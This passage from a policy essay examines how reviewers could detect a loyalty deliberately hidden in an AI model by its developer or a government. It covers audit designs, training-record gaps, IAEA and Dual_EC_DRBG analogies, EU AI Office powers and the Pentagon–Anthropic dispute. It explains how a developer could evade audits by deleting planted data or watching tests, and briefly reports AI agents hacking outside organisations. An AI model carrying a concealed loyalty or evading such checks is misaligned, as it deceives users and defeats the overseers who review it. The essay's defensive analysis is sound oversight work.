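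Models from different companies are also unlikely to share the same loyalty. If Halden's model favours Halden's chief executive, models from Google or Anthropic probably don't. A ministry could give the same bids to all three models and investigate if only Halden's summary left out the fines. This comparison is the most practical of Banerjee's points because it needs neither Halden's cooperation nor access to its weights. It would fail if one person had compromised several companies, or if one company got so far ahead that no other company's model could check its model's work. Banerjee thinks one company is more likely than not to get that far ahead.

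He compares finding loyalties with finding accidental misalignment, which is itself hard, and doesn't claim that loyalties are easy to find. He also isn't confident that developers have the monitoring and logging his argument requires.

### Why incomplete training records prove little

Training records could contain evidence that testers can't get from the model itself. A log might show that someone started an unexplained training run late at night, added a folder of conversations about road contracts, and approved the result alone. The screening experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggests that the training data could also expose the loyalty directly.

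Such records would also help testers distinguish a deliberate loyalty from an accidental one, which they cannot do reliably from behaviour or activations. For Grok 4, complete records with no relevant instruction or training data would have supported xAI's explanation.

Halden decides what the records contain. If it removes the folder of planted conversations before it hands over the rest, reviewers could screen millions of honest examples and find nothing. Better screening wouldn't help, because reviewers can screen only the data they receive. If they find a planted conversation, they have strong evidence of a hidden loyalty even if half the archive is missing, but they can't conclude much from a clean archive unless they know that it is complete.

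Reviewers could test this by repeating part of the training. They would train a copy of one saved checkpoint on the data Halden listed and check whether the result matched the next checkpoint, allowing for small numerical differences between chips. If Halden had left out the planted conversations, the two shouldn't match. But a few random checks would probably miss the gap. If the record divides training into 1,000 stretches and Halden falsified one, repeating 50 at random has a 5% chance of including it. Reviewers would do better to start with the final stages, which are usually much smaller than pretraining and whose effects no later training could have undone.

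Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a more rigorous version, in which a developer proves mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and reviewers would also have to check where the random numbers used in training came from. The idea suits a company that only supplies computing power for someone else's procedure better than it suits Halden, which designs the procedure and chooses the data. Even a perfect proof that Halden trained on a particular set of examples wouldn't show that those examples were harmless.

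Reviewers could look outside Halden for copies of its records. A cloud provider may know when a training run took place, and a data supplier may have kept the files it sold. Employees may also remember a run that the official log omits. These sources could show that something is missing, but they couldn't recover the planted examples if Halden had made them on its own computers and deleted them. Under a voluntary agreement, nobody can compel the company to explain what is missing.

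## Reviewing a developer that may be deceiving the reviewer

Government reviews currently depend on the developer's help. Halden knows its model better than anyone else, so if the company were honest, asking its engineers where to look would be the quickest way to find the model's faults. But if its leaders have planted a loyalty in the model, they can make every choice the review leaves to them in a way that helps hide it.

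### Two kinds of review

| Question | Review of a cooperative developer | Review of a developer under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model? | The developer offers the version it plans to release | The reviewers choose from a full list of checkpoints, variants and internal models |
| How much notice does the developer get? | Weeks, on agreed dates | Hours for records and interviews, days for setting up tests |
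| Who supplies the tools and computers? | The developer, mostly | The reviewers, or sealed hardware that the developer can't monitor |
| Whose records count? | The developer's | The developer's, where outside evidence confirms them |
| Who talks to the reviewers? | Staff the developer nominates | Anyone the reviewers name, including former staff and contractors |
| Who hears of a finding first? | The developer's engineers | An authority outside the company |
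| What follows a refusal? | The reviewers note the gap | The refusal counts against the developer, and the release may have to wait |

In a cooperative review, Halden tells the reviewers which model it plans to release and what worries its staff. Its engineers set up access and help when a test breaks. The reviewers send Halden their draft findings, and Halden fixes the faults before launch. This probably works better than a more hostile review when the concern is that a model might help someone make a poison gas.

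If the reviewers suspect Halden, they should secure the evidence before they reveal what they are looking for. They would first collect a list of every saved model, a hash of each one and a copy of the training logs, and only then choose which models to test.

How much notice reviewers should give Halden depends on what it could do in that time. Removing a loyalty from a large model and checking that it is gone probably takes days or weeks, but deleting a folder of planted conversations takes seconds. So reviewers need the records almost immediately, even if they can wait a few days for access to the model.

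Halden can also learn a lot by watching the tests. If the reviewers send questions about paving bids to Halden's servers, its staff can read them and tell the chief executive. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments where the company can't observe or influence the tests. They also want companies to promise not to keep or train on auditors' questions. That promise is useful from an honest developer, but Halden's reviewers would have to rely on the secure environment.

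The company's safety team might know nothing about the loyalty. A contractor who wrote strange training examples, or an engineer who scheduled an unexplained training run, could be much more helpful. The reviewers should pick these people themselves and talk to them without their managers present.

A suspected developer should still be able to respond. AISI's blue team wrongly suspected honest models, and a similar mistake about a real company could ruin it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors before auditors finalise their conclusions. Reviewers can give Halden that chance after copying the evidence, and can keep some test questions secret in case Halden retrains the model.

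Refusals need consequences, because otherwise a chief executive with something to hide will always refuse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, and they cite existing standards for financial audits. A financial auditor who can't get the evidence they need can qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which alarms investors. A refusal doesn't prove deception, though, since Halden might be protecting its customers' private data. Somebody independent should quickly decide whether its reason is good enough.

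### The four assurance levels

Few reviews fit neatly into either column of the table. Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it assumes about honesty | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Undisclosed models; any intentional concealment |
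| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, computing accounts, relevant internal messages | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
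| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, full access for several independent teams | The company may cheat whenever it can | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and either of the higher levels of assurance several million dollars a year. At those prices, CAISI's entire annual allocation of $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 limited audits, or continuous high assurance for perhaps three companies. Five large developers have announced agreements with CAISI.

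Government reviews of unreleased models seem to belong at the limited level. Testers get versions with fewer safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues report that a few government collaborations have tried deeper access, including to written reasoning and internal documents. A limited audit already includes both. No public evidence shows that either institute can check what a company tells it about training. Executive Order 14409 also allows at most 30 days of early access. A moderate audit takes months, so a review confined to those 30 days could not reach that level even if Halden shared every file.

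CAISI's tests of Chinese models are harder to place on the scale. Its staff had DeepSeek's weights on their own computers, which is deeper access than a limited audit requires, but they couldn't examine the company itself. The scale is based on what an auditor knows about the developer as a whole, so good access to one model doesn't raise a review's rating much.

Halden's loyalty would probably survive a limited or moderate audit, since both assume that nobody is deliberately hiding anything. High assurance is more promising because the auditors get the training data and can screen it for planted conversations. But their accounting of computing use would expose only major undisclosed runs, and a small training run may be enough to plant a narrow loyalty. Only very high assurance is meant to catch the loyalty if Halden hid both the run and its data.

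Even an audit at that level might not look for hidden loyalties, because the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover leave a gap. These include misuse by malicious actors and behaviour that developers and users did not intend. A loyalty planted on the chief executive's orders is intended behaviour, and the customers who trigger it aren't misusing the model. An audit contract would therefore have to name hidden loyalties.

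### Why the highest level comes from arms control

Auditors in other industries usually offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues found no good definition of "very high assurance" in the auditing literature, so they turned to the verification of arms control treaties. A government that gives up weapons has to know whether its rival has done the same, and it must assume that the rival can use a state's resources to cheat. Brundage and colleagues also think the United States and China may one day need to check each other's compliance with basic AI safety rules.

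Some of the proposed methods would be unusual in an ordinary company audit. Auditors would destroy samples of computer hardware to look for tampering, pay whistleblowers who report undeclared computing power, and attack their own verification system to find its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement would probably be necessary at this level, although they want private firms to do most auditing.

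### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. About twice a year, inspectors visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and confirmed that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was there.

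Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors didn't visit. The agency had the right to request special inspections elsewhere but had never used it to search for a hidden programme.

The scale of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks taking away enrichment equipment. In September inspectors in Baghdad found documents about weapons design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days to stop them leaving with the papers.

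Inspectors now distinguish between a declaration's correctness and its completeness. Iraq correctly declared its reactor fuel, but its declarations as a whole were badly incomplete. Portfolio blindness is the same problem of incompleteness in an audit of an AI company.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt alongside their existing agreements. It widened inspections in three main ways:

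- **Declarations.** States have to describe much more than their nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site.
- **Access.** Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice.
- **Samples.** Inspectors can wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium, which can reveal work that a state has not declared.

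Outside nuclear sites, the protocol generally allows inspections only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. States can also restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, provided that the inspectors can still answer their question.

### Where the comparison holds for AI

The lesson about completeness transfers well, since Halden's reviewers also need some way to discover what the company has left out of its declarations.

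Nuclear inspectors look for missing material with a simple calculation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 507 kg has 3 kg unaccounted for. Computing accounts apply the same calculation to an AI company's chips.

Accounting of this kind is much less useful for detecting a hidden loyalty than for detecting plutonium diverted to a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one weapon. A very large reprocessing plant can separate about eight tonnes a year, so inspectors there are looking for a discrepancy of one part in a thousand, which measurement errors already make difficult to detect. By contrast, training a narrow loyalty into a model might take less than a millionth of the computing power of a frontier training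 run.

Physical evidence is also harder to get rid of. Particles of enriched uranium can stay in a building for years after the equipment has gone, while Halden can delete a file and its backups in an afternoon. Training leaves traces in a model's weights, but nobody can yet interpret them as reliably as a laboratory can analyze a dust sample. Highly enriched uranium is also suspicious wherever it turns up, unlike a file of conversations about road contracts.

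AI reviewers could have an easier job than the IAEA in one respect, because the IAEA can't force its way into a country. When it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty. States also choose whether to adopt the Additional Protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Halden, however, is a company subject to national law. If lawmakers gave reviewers the power, a court could order a search of its offices, and its chief executive couldn't leave the country's jurisdiction nearly as easily as a state can leave a treaty.

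### The European AI Office's powers

The European Union has already given some of these powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines.

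Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can test a model itself to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the documents the Office has received are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a serious and potentially widespread risk from a very capable model. Neither ground requires proof that the company has done anything wrong.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access can include a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. These rules took effect on 10 August, according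 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

On paper, this access resembles high assurance, and the power over logging would keep Halden from watching the tests. Halden would still get some warning, because a request for access has to state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. The regulation doesn't list training data among the things evaluators can see, though employee-level access might well include it.

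### How the Office has used its powers

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies.

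Two of the inquiries became more serious. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

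On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The published accounts describe requests for information, not a compulsory evaluation or a fine, so the Commission's strongest powers remain untested.

### Could the Office reach a hidden loyalty?

Halden's paperwork may give the Office its easiest legal route. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation of how they trained a model and what they designed it to optimise for. If Halden trained its model to protect the chief executive and left that out, the documentation is false. The Office could then treat the omission as a breach without showing that a few slanted road bids threaten European society.

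The systemic-risk route would suit a broad loyalty better. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and mentions high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. A model that skews legislators' briefings could fit that description, but the paving-firm loyalty almost certainly wouldn't.

The Act may not cover Halden's research model. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing beyond the Act. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly, as covering most internal use in the EU. On that reading, the Act might cover the research model once Halden's staff relied on it for ordinary work, though a court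 may have to decide.

The Office also relies heavily on what companies choose to measure. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers still partly define what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that they are not required to disclose these as decisions. Halden could choose only tests that don't check for loyalties and pass all of them. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would at least let the Office see that Halden had never looked for a loyalty.

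The Commission can urgently order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. Neither the British nor the American institute has a comparable power. But the power applies only in the EU, and Halden could launch elsewhere first.

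So the Office could probably investigate a hidden loyalty in a product sold in Europe if it had a reason to suspect one and enough skilled people to look.

### What suspicion costs

The most obvious constraint is skilled staff. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counted 40 people working on AI safety across the whole Office. Thoroughly investigating one frontier developer would be much more work than AISI's auditing game. It could easily occupy a third of the EU unit for months, during which those staff could not test whether models help people make bioweapons.

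Suspicion can also make honest companies less candid. Aviation has a partial solution to this problem. In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes. AI reviewers could offer similar terms, waiving fines for developers that report an accidental slant but not for those that planted one on purpose. A guilty developer would also call its slant accidental, so reviewers would need to see the training records before granting protection.

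Brundage and colleagues point out that penetration testers, who break into companies' computer systems at the companies' request, behave like attackers but often get on well with their clients. This suggests that reviewers can use adversarial methods and still have a good relationship with the developer. It is weaker evidence about a developer that is trying to deceive the reviewer, because a client who hires a penetration tester wants the holes found.

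Trade secrets are a more serious worry. A copy of a frontier model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and each extra copy is another target for thieves. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working in the company's offices on monitored devices, or by dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. The EU requires its outside experts to have security procedures and lets developers object to an expert who lacks independence. These precautions are sensible, but working in Halden's offices makes it easier for Halden to watch the reviewers. Sealed hardware might eventually satisfy both sides, though it isn't ready for the largest models.

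Developers will complain most about delay. A moderate audit takes months, and by then a developer may have released another model. Even getting access can be slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes a wait of about three months.

A review that allows for deception by the developer doesn't always have to delay a release. If Halden's model favours a paving firm, the damage builds up over many contracts, so a regulator that can recall the model could let customers use it while the investigation continues. The case for waiting is stronger if the model will brief ministers, control weapons or help train its successor, because a recall might not undo the harm.

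### Intermediate steps

Governments could borrow parts of the adversarial design without treating every company as a suspect. Random selection is one of the easiest to adopt. Halden would give the reviewers a hash of every checkpoint and variant it had saved. The reviewers would then pick some at random, and Halden would have to produce the matching files. Because Halden would commit to the list before the draw, it couldn't quietly replace a model that had a hidden loyalty with a clean one.

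Suppose the list has 200 models, five of them carry the loyalty, and the reviewers draw 20. The chance that they draw at least one of the five is:

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196) ≈ 41%

Testers would still have to recognise the loyalty, so they should also test every version that customers use and select at random from the rest. Random selection can't pick a model that Halden leaves off the list, and only outside evidence could reveal that such a model exists.

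Reviewers could also start with a light review and escalate only for cause. Causes would include a hash that doesn't match, missing logs, a credible tip from an employee, an unexplained gap between two names in a matched comparison, and an unjustified refusal. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, which could supply some of the tips. The list of causes should be public, partly so that officials can't escalate against a company because they dislike its politics.

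A flag from a light review justifies a closer look, but it doesn't show that the model has a hidden loyalty, so announcing it would be unfair. Suppose ten of 1,000 reviewed models have hidden loyalties, and the review flags half of those ten and 5% of the rest. It would flag five models with hidden loyalties and about 50 without, so a flagged model would have only about a 9% chance of having one.

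The same review misses the other five loyal models, and it is more likely to miss a carefully planted loyalty than a crude one. Escalation for cause would therefore work best alongside a few deep reviews chosen by lottery. If Halden had a 20% chance of a deep review each year, it would have a 67% chance of at least one within five years, which might be enough to worry a chief executive. A lottery would also protect honest companies, because customers and investors who learned that Halden was undergoing a deep review couldn't assume that anybody suspected it.

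## When the government wants the loyalty

So far the reviewers have wanted to find the loyalty hidden in Halden's model. Now suppose Halden sells the model to federal agencies and the loyalty serves the president. When a Senate aide asks for the best arguments against a new executive order, the model leaves out the strongest one. CAISI's staff might notice this, but they work for the president, so they might not report it.

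### The executive branch as reviewer and customer

FAI, which wants federal testers to look for loyalties to developers, argues that the same testers have no incentive to look for loyalties to the executive branch. The administration has a strong reason to find out whether a model on thousands of government computers favours Halden or a foreign state, because the administration would suffer if it did. A model that favoured the administration would instead harm Congress, the courts, the opposition and the public. FAI says that every institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch.

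Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as everyone else, so the same model may draft both a department's defence of a policy and a senator's questions about it.

The executive branch can also give developers strong reasons to please it. FAI names four:

- **Contracts.** In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, made deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
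- **Export licences.** The Commerce Department decides who may export advanced chips.
- **Antitrust.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can take a developer to court.
- **Security approvals.** Without them, agencies can't buy a product at all.

These levers aren't equally strong. A $200 million contract is small for the largest developers, while losing a security approval could shut a developer out of many agencies at once. Export licences matter mostly for data centres abroad, since a company doesn't need one to install chips in the United States. But the Commerce Department, which issues those licences, also houses CAISI, so the same department may be testing Halden's model and deciding on its licences.

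FAI's precedent comes from the Biden administration, whose officials pressed social media companies during the pandemic to remove posts the officials considered misinformation. When the companies were slow to cooperate, officials talked publicly about antitrust action and changing the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

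FAI also argues that officials don't have to ask for the loyalty, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants. In another version of the same essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest that a firm might bias its models unprompted if it thought this would win faster approvals or better contracts.

This would make an investigation much harder. If Halden's leaders planted the loyalty on their own initiative, there would be no White House order to find, and the president might not know about the loyalty. All the evidence would be at Halden, and it might amount to a revised instruction telling the people who grade the model's answers to mark down "unfair" criticism of the administration.

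FAI's case is about incentives. There is no public evidence that any American administration has asked a developer for a hidden loyalty. A new president would also have the motive and the access to expose a loyalty to the previous president, which should deter officials from ordering one. But that exposure could take years, and developers replace their models every few months.

### Conditions, pressure and covert loyalties

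Governments influence AI models in many ways, and most of them are not covert. It helps to keep three apart.

An open condition of purchase is a published rule about what the government will buy. A developer can decline to sell, and critics can read the rule. The government applies pressure when it uses some other power, such as a licence or a blacklist, to change how a model behaves or what its developer allows. This pressure can be public or private, and it can affect customers who have nothing to do with the government. A model with a covert loyalty serves officials without its users' knowledge.

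| Case | What the government did | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| US order against "woke AI", 2025 | Set neutrality rules for models that agencies buy | Open condition of purchase |
| Pentagon's demand to Anthropic, early 2026 | Insisted on a contract term allowing all lawful uses | Open condition of purchase |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | Declared Claude a supply chain risk after the company refused | Public pressure |
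| China's pre-release assessments | Made political tests a condition of public release | Open, but compulsory for the whole market |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | Issued an encryption standard with a suspected secret weakness | Covert, if the suspicion is right |

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and that are ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

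Read literally, the second principle forbids a hidden loyalty to the president. It is one of the few American rules that would.

But the agencies that buy the models decide what counts as neutral, and all of them answer to the president. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a developer that is unsure what counts as neutral still knows which political side the administration favors. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the rules may also have to pay for the removal of its model.

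December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to obtain at least a vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including how the vendor trained the model and tested it for bias, but the guidance discourages them from demanding sensitive technical data such as weights. Halden could hand over all the required documents without revealing anything about its loyalty.

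The order covers only what the government buys, but its effects may reach further, because a developer might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for agencies. In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. NIST is CAISI's parent body, so the executive branch was rewriting the reviewer's reference document as well as the government's purchasing requirements.

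### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as an argument about contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February.

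The Pentagon could then have bought another company's model. Instead, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The exclusion also affects contractors that use Claude in the department's systems.

One of the Pentagon's reasons was similar to the worry about hidden loyalties. Emil Michael, an under secretary, pointed out that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and doubted whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said that it had no remote "kill switch".

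On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority read the 2018 procurement law as covering any manipulation that could deny the government a product's function, even if well intentioned, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch didn't decide the case, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department needs new versions.

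Judge Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" to mean subversive and deceptive acts. Her reading would still cover Halden's paving-firm loyalty, which is deceptive, but not a restriction a company openly writes into its contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is close to FAI's point about anticipation, since the next company would know the risk without being threatened.

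The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation.

The exclusion remains in force while the litigation continues. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a different law, and the Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with that result under that law's narrower definition. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted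 that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

This dispute shows how far the executive branch will go when a developer refuses it something, although nobody asked for a hidden loyalty and both sides stated their terms in public. Anthropic was still sharing models with the government, and in May, two months after the designation, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company to reflect the administration's priorities. No public evidence links the renegotiation to the dispute, but a company in that position has good reason to avoid another dispute with the government.

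### China's pre-release assessments

China tests models for political content before the public can use them, and it publishes the rules. Since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

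A technical document from February 2024 sets out how to do the assessment, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps largely the same approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the country's image. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions across all 31 risks, then meet these thresholds:

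| Test | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

Under the last row, a developer can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so it has to give acceptable answers to them.

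Developers run the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it, but officials check too. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator's staff were questioning models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance.

The Chinese government has announced what it wants from models, so this loyalty isn't hidden in the ordinary sense. But developers don't publish their question banks, and a user in another country who downloads a Chinese model may never have heard of the government's rules. CAISI found that DeepSeek's and Kimi's answers were slanted towards Beijing's positions.

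The Chinese system also shows that a government can measure political slant before release, at modest cost, when it knows which answers it wants. But a model that met every threshold could still favour its developer's chief executive or a particular official on subjects the questions don't cover.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The closest American precedent for a covert loyalty involves NIST and a random-number generator. Encryption depends on random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can predict a key can read the messages it encrypts. Computers usually start with a small secret number, called the state, and use it to generate a long stream of numbers that look random.

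Dual_EC_DRBG did this with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. If s is the current state and x(…) means a point's horizontal coordinate, each round works like this:

output = x(s × Q), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(s × P)

Now suppose that whoever chose the points kept a secret number d, for which P = d × Q. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point s × Q. Multiplying it by d gives:

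d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

That reveals the next state and therefore every later output. Someone without d can't do this, so the weakness would be useful only to the person who planted it.

The NSA supplied the generator and its points. Emails NIST later released show that in 2004 NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where Q had come from. A member of the drafting group replied that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q in a way outsiders could check, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST included Dual_EC_DRBG in a standard in June 2006 anyway, as one of four approved generators. It was much slower than the others, and researchers had already found that its output wasn't perfectly random.

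In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, of Microsoft, showed that a secret d could exist and what its owner could do with it. They were careful not to accuse NIST of planting it. NIST did not advise against using the generator until six years later. The standard described how to generate new points, but developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, later said that products seeking federal certification had to use the original ones.

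In September 2013 The New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it through. According to an internal memo, the agency eventually became the "sole editor". That December the journalist Joseph Menn reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

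The documents show that the NSA promoted the generator, that it ran a programme to influence commercial encryption standards, and that the points allowed for a secret key, d. Nobody has published d or proved that the NSA kept it. Most cryptographers infer that it did, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for refusing to generate Q openly.

Within days of the story breaking, NIST advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment, while denying that it would deliberately weaken a standard. A panel of outside experts reported in 2014 that NIST should have enough cryptographers of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST removed the generator from the standard in 2015 and published a more open process for developing standards in 2016. The NSA's director of research called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator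 after 2007 "regrettable".

Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with a different Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that Q with one of their own, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper disclosed the unauthorised code only in December 2015. A government that gets a loyalty planted in a model runs a similar risk, because someone else may learn how to use it.

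A model is harder to check than this standard. NIST published the whole algorithm, so two outsiders could spot the problem by reading it. Even then, it took six years and a leak before NIST told people to stop using the generator. Halden's weights are private, and nobody could find a loyalty by reading them. NIST also still has to work with the NSA, whose director now decides which AI models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409.

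### CAISI and the White House

In 2026 the White House became more closely involved in CAISI's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

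In November the Associated Press reported the informal arrangement described earlier, citing two former officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. According to the story, which ABC News carried, critics worry that the executive branch could politicise the center's decisions, or that someone could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others argued that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which would matter given CAISI's small budget. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

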